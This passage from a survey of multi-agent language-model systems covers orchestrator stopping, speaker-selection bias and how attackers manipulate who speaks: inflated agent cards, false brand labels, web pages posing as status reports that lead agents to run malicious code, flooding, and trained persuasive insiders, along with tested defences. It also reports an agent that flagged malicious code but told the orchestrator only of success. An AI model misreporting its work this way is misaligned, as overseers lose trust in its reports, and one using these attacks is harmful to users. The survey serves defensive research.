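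Developers rarely train an orchestrator to decide when a discussion should end. Zhang surveyed 84 papers and systems related to training groups of agents, covering work up to May 2026. Zhang found methods for training orchestrators to create agents, assign work, manage communication and combine results, but none that explicitly trained the decision to stop. The systems stopped after a fixed number of steps or when they got an outside signal, such as confirmation that the answer was right.

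A sensible orchestrator would continue as long as

*expected gain from another step* > *cost of that step*

In the payroll example, another message adds little once an agent has posted the correct total, but a lot if the ledger agent hasn't spoken yet. The orchestrator has to estimate this value before anyone has written the message, which is difficult.

Zhang's selection isn't exhaustive. Park and colleagues came close to training agents to decide when to stop in their finance teams, where any speaker could end the discussion. But they rewarded only the final answer, so agents had no direct reason to use fewer messages.

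### AI facilitators in human groups

An AI system can also lead a discussion among people, usually with much less power. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) added an AI facilitator to text chats between three people. The facilitator could post at any time, but the people could post in any order and ignore its advice. Each group discussed a policy, negotiated over real money and tried to agree on a charity.

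In the first study, 144 groups had a facilitator with instructions the researchers had written for each task. A language model then used most of those conversations, along with the participants' feedback, to write one set of rules for all three tasks. In the second study, 154 new groups had a facilitator that followed these rules.

The new facilitator took 24.7% fewer turns and wrote 29.0% fewer words. People felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction, and members of the same group gave more similar ratings of their experience. The groups remained about as productive.

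The new rules changed both what the facilitator wrote and how often, so the improvement may not come from its restraint. Liu and colleagues also compared groups from two separate studies. Neither study included groups without a facilitator, so the results don't show whether having one helps. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment didn't measure whether a facilitator makes decisions more accurate.

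### Biases instead of goals

The theory of agenda setting assumes that the chair prefers a particular outcome. An orchestrator may have no preference unless its instructions or an outsider give it one. But it may still be biased, for example by favouring the first agent on its list or asking only about the latest message.

A chair's bias can have a large effect even if the chair doesn't plan ahead. In the example from Ali and colleagues, the chair gets W by treating every round as if it were the last and proposing the best option that will pass. An orchestrator with a slight preference for cheap itineraries could unintentionally steer a group of trip-planning agents in the same way, if the agents' preferences met the same conditions. Agents that run on the same model may rank the options too similarly for this to happen often, but the orchestrator would still influence who speaks and when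 the discussion ends.

An orchestrator that stays out of the debate, as a chair does under Robert's Rules, can still be biased in how it chooses speakers. A developer can test for one such bias by running the same questions many times, first with the orchestrator's list of agents in a fixed order and then with the list shuffled before each run. If the group's answers vary more when the list is shuffled, its order is affecting the decision.

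## How can someone manipulate who speaks and who is heard?

An orchestrator may have no goal of its own, but other people can exploit how it tends to behave. Suppose someone wants the three payroll agents to conclude that no tax is due. They could try to make the orchestrator pass over the ledger agent when it selects speakers. They could have an ally speak last, or take up a larger share of the discussion by filling the transcript with messages about the payroll sheet. They could also plant a false statement that later speakers repeat.

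### Names, descriptions and brands

A developer who builds a whole group usually writes every agent's description, but when an orchestrator looks for agents run by other organizations, those organizations write the descriptions. Agent2Agent, a standard that Google released in April 2025, has each agent publish a card with its name, description and skills. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that an orchestrator can read a card and choose the agent without any person checking it. The study probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 cards, so public use is still small.

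Small differences between cards can have large effects. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) wrote 106 flight-booking requests and had two older models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, choose between near-identical booking agents.

| Difference between the two cards | Card the models usually picked | How often |
|---|---|---|
| One name was three times as long | Shorter name | 96.7% |
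| One description appeared three times over | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description was positive, the other negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| The descriptions were closer in tone | More positive description | 84% |

A selector has good reason to avoid an agent with a negative description. Its preference for an agent with a repeated description is more worrying, because the repetition adds no information.

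*Advertising to Agents* (2026) found something similar for tools, such as weather services. All five models tested favoured sales copy, in the form of praise that makes no checkable claim, over a neutral description. A warning in the models' instructions helped with only one.

The claimed identity of the model behind an agent can also affect whether the agent is heard. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator had to work through four other agents. One of the four had a risky goal, such as following instructions hidden in a web page. The orchestrators included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. When the list of agents correctly showed which ones belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky agent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the list reversed those labels, the figure was 74.6%.

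The label may not explain the whole rise, because the set of models changed along with the label in the examples that Mao and colleagues print. The effect was also smaller by the end of the process. The risky agent's response governed what the system did in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%.

When the orchestrator had to consult all four agents, it adopted unsafe advice about half as often, in 33.5% of the tasks where an agent gave such advice instead of 63.8%. But even then, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks and decided the outcome in only 25.0%, so consulting an agent doesn't guarantee that its response will influence the decision.

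### Hijacking the orchestrator

Attackers can also influence an orchestrator through the material its agents read. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, had groups of agents open a web page containing text that imitated an agent's status report. The agent that read the page passed on the false report. The orchestrator then called an agent that could run code, and that agent ran the attacker's program. The attack works by changing which agent acts next, so it can succeed even when individual agents resist direct orders to misbehave.

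According to the paper, hostile web content succeeded in an average of 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the system. Earlier attacks that planted direct instructions almost never worked on the same systems.

A fixed speaking order gave no protection. Averaging the paper's web results across models gives attack success rates in AutoGen of 77% for round-robin, 70% for a selector and 67% for Magentic-One, which adds a written plan. The paper reports averages of 58%, 64% and 58%, respectively, but these seem to come from a separate test with a hostile local file. An attacker can't change the order of a round-robin, but the agent that runs code gets a turn anyway and can read the false report in the transcript.

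In several runs on another toolkit, CrewAI, an agent recognized that the code was malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported only success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told the agent to run the code. All the models in these tests are now old.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared several routes for attacking a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 50 versions of each of 14 kinds of attack on three older models and reported the highest success rate among the three models.

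| Route of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The user's input | 19% |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the group | 28% |
| Messages between agents | 31% |
| Documents and other tool outputs | 43% |

Paul and Nandy argue that attacks through the orchestrator do the most damage, because they turn one compromised agent into a failure of the whole system. This is plausible, but they measured only how often attacks made an agent act outside its permitted role, not how much harm followed.

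### Taking up the floor

Two of those attacks targeted the length of the discussion. One had an agent write so much that the orchestrator lost track of its own instructions, and it worked in 28% of attempts. The other kept the orchestrator from ending a compromised discussion, and it worked in 24%. Long messages can do harm even without an attack. In TeamGym, long messages from uninformed agents obscured the key facts.

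Under self-selection, an agent that always outbids the others gets every turn the rule allows it, so an attacker doesn't need to write long messages. A cap on each agent's turns prevents this only if one person can't control several agents. Someone who adds three agents to a group of two gets 60% of the turns in an ordinary round-robin.

### The sheriff who speaks last

Some versions of Werewolf have a sheriff, a player with formal control over the discussion. Du and Zhang (2024), in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, studied a seven-player version in which the sheriff decided which neighbour spoke first, then spoke last and recommended a vote. In the main experiment, the program appointed the sheriff but told the players that they had elected that player.

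The other players, all running on one older model, stated how they would vote just before the sheriff's closing speech and cast their actual votes just after it. Depending on which model played the sheriff, between 4% and 15% of them switched to the sheriff's choice. Between 46% and 57% changed their vote in some way, so the speech seems to have led players to change their votes more often than it won them over to the sheriff's choice.

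Du and Zhang's study doesn't isolate the effect of speaking last, because the sheriff also had a title and a duty to summarize, and no ordinary player spoke last for comparison. The study also didn't measure the effect of choosing the speaking order, which amounted to choosing which of two players would start.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer Werewolf study, also leaves the question open. In its version of the game, an elected sheriff sets the speaking order, speaks last and casts 1.5 votes, but the study varied only how players worded their messages, for example by making them blunter or more polite. The wording didn't affect how much other agents trusted the speaker, and no effect on votes remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

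Li and colleagues' method could isolate the effect of speaking position. They saved each game at the start of a day and replayed it with and without a change. Researchers could replay a day with the sheriff's speech moved word for word to the beginning. They would also need replays without the change for comparison, because 14% to 16% of votes differed even when nothing was changed. Some of the switching that Du and Zhang observed may also be due to chance.

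Position may matter most when an agent can take an action that is hard to undo. Mao and colleagues built tasks in which an orchestrator hears from four agents. Among cases where all four had replied and at least one reply contained contradicting evidence, the risk continued to spread in 13.4% when the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% when it came after. The researchers didn't assign the timing at random, so other differences between the runs may contribute to the gap. Still, it makes sense for an agent that checks the work to speak before the one that carries it out.

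### A persuasive insider

An attacker inside the group may not need a special position. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, put one hostile agent in debates with three honest ones. The agents answered multiple-choice questions alone, then revised their answers over several rounds of simultaneous replies. The hostile agent argued for a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen at random. Only the honest agents' votes counted, so it had to persuade them.

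| Insider | Accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained model | 61.0% |
| Best persuader from earlier research | 42.8% |
| Model trained to persuade these agents | 25.4% |

The trained insider did far more damage than the untrained one, so most of the harm came from skill at persuasion, not from the presence of a dissenter. The insider ran on a smaller model than the honest agents.

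The insider was also hard to spot. A separate model that read each transcript correctly named the insider in only 13.0% of debates, and it accused somebody in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. A developer could therefore learn very little from its accusations.

Having the agents answer independently first didn't protect the group once they had read the insider's arguments. A vote on those first answers would have excluded the insider entirely, but also anything useful the discussion might have added. A developer could record votes from before and after the discussion and have a person check any question where the discussion overturned the original majority.

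Ju and colleagues varied who could read the insider's messages in a game where honest agents try to agree on a number. Everyone replied at once, so this study doesn't isolate speaking position either. The insider did the most damage when all the honest agents could read its messages, less when two could, and none when only one could. A designer could therefore limit an insider's influence by restricting who can read its messages, but the same restriction would reduce the reach of an honest agent with an important fact.

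### Does a shared transcript protect a group?

If every agent reads the whole conversation, more of them have a chance to notice an attack. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, offer this as one reason the AutoGen toolkit resisted more attacks than the CrewAI toolkit. They built the same university information system in both and tried 13 attacks with each of five models. In the AutoGen version, agents handed the conversation to one another with its full history. In the CrewAI version, a central orchestrator assigned tasks and collected the results, and the other agents never communicated directly with one another.

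The AutoGen version rejected 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%) and the CrewAI version 20 of 65 (30.8%). Nguyen and Husain suggest that an orchestrator may leave out suspicious details when it rewords a request, so the agent that receives the task can't recognize the attack. They also suggest each hand-off gives a model another chance to refuse.

Nguyen and Husain didn't test these explanations separately, and the toolkits differ in other ways. Each combination of model, toolkit and attack ran only once, and one model, Grok 2, accounts for six of AutoGen's 14 extra rejections. They also counted an attack as rejected if the agents made no progress with it, for instance by passing it back and forth. Some of AutoGen's extra rejections may therefore come from agents getting stuck instead of recognizing a threat.

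Other evidence gives less reason to rely on a shared conversation. In tests by Triedman and colleagues, hostile web content worked against AutoGen's round-robin at least as often as against its selector. In a small round-robin chat run by Qiao and colleagues, a prompt that made one agent break its instructions tended to work on the others too. All the agents had received such prompts and ran on the same model, so they may have shared a weakness rather than influenced one another. In the one case where an agent leaked a secret that the other two didn't know, they didn't repeat it.

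Extra readers help less the more similar they are. Suppose each of four agents has a 30% chance of noticing an attack. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If they all notice or miss the same things, the chance stays at 30%. An agent that notices an attack must also be able to stop what happens next. The CrewAI agent that wrote a warning beside the malicious code did not stop it.

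The results from Mao and colleagues suggest that giving an orchestrator better information isn't enough to reduce a risky agent's influence. They ran orchestrators on three software platforms that differed in how much of the other agents' replies the orchestrator received. A safer response was visible in 65.6% of tasks on one platform and 20.0% on another, yet the risky agent determined what the system did in about a fifth of tasks on all three. The platforms ran different sets of models, so the comparison is rough.

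A shared transcript is probably safer than a central orchestrator when the agents run on different models and any of them can halt an action. If the agents are all copies of one model, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either design.

### Which defences have researchers tested?

The table matches each risk with possible defences. "Untested" means that none of these studies tried the defence.

| What the attacker captures | Defence | Evidence |
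|---|---|---|
| The selector's choice | Vetting descriptions | Tested: worked well with the best checker, badly with the worst |
| The selector's choice | Hiding which model runs each agent | Tested: helped on most measures |
| The selector's choice | A selector that doesn't read free text | Untested |
| The selector's choice | Fixed order | Tested: didn't stop hostile web content |
| A position | Random speaking order | Untested |
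| A share of the talk | Caps on turns | Untested |
| A share of the talk | Limits on message length | Tested only as part of a wider filter |
| Content | Filtering messages | Tested: helped partly |
| Content | Training agents to resist persuasion | Tested: removed most of the harm |
| Any of these | Logging each selection | Untested, though monitoring message patterns worked well |

To vet descriptions, or cards, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues combined fixed checks with a language model that judges whether a card is trying to manipulate its reader. When they inserted attacks into real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a set of artificial cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks. Even the model that did best on real cards would need human help, because if 1% of 1,000 cards were manipulated, it would catch about ten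 and also flag about 17 honest ones.

A digital signature can't replace this check, because it proves who published a card but not that the description is true. Certifying identities may increase harm. When Mao and colleagues tried it with one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3, harm rose on all three platforms, though only barely on one. They suggest that certification makes a misleading label more credible. Hiding identities improved 20 of 24 measures, but final harm still rose slightly on two of the three platforms.

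*Advertising to Agents* recommends keeping providers' sales text away from the model that chooses, listing capabilities in structured fields and shuffling the list. This should remove the effect of flattering prose, but a provider could still list a false capability. A fixed or random speaking order doesn't depend on descriptions, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading hostile content when its turn comes.

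Paul and Nandy tested four defences, separately and together. A monitor that watched for unusual patterns of messages cut the success rate of attacks through the orchestrator from 28% to 4.5%. It is the closest thing in these studies to logged selections, because it relies on a record of which agents contact which. A message filter with a length limit cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%. But attacks through messages between agents, the category that includes flooding, still succeeded 31% of the time with the filter in place.

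Signing each message cut the success rate of attacks in that category to 2.8%. This effect is surprisingly large, because a genuine agent that has been misled can still sign a false message. With all four defences in place, 4.2% of attacks overall still succeeded according to the paper, although its figures for the separate categories imply about 3.2%. The attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better.

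Ju and colleagues tried three ways of filtering messages to counter the persuasive insider. The filters raised accuracy from 25.4% to between 32.3% and 46.1%. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack worked much better, giving them 68.8% accuracy with the insider present and 71.3% without it. The trained agents also resisted an earlier persuader they hadn't been trained against. The researchers didn't retrain the insider to overcome the new defence.

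The fourth defence that Paul and Nandy tested limits the damage after an attacker has captured a turn. The software gives each agent only the tools its role requires, so a compromised document reader can't run code, whatever the transcript contains. In their tests, this stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. It wouldn't protect the payroll agents from a wrong conclusion, because an agent can write that no tax is due without using any tools.
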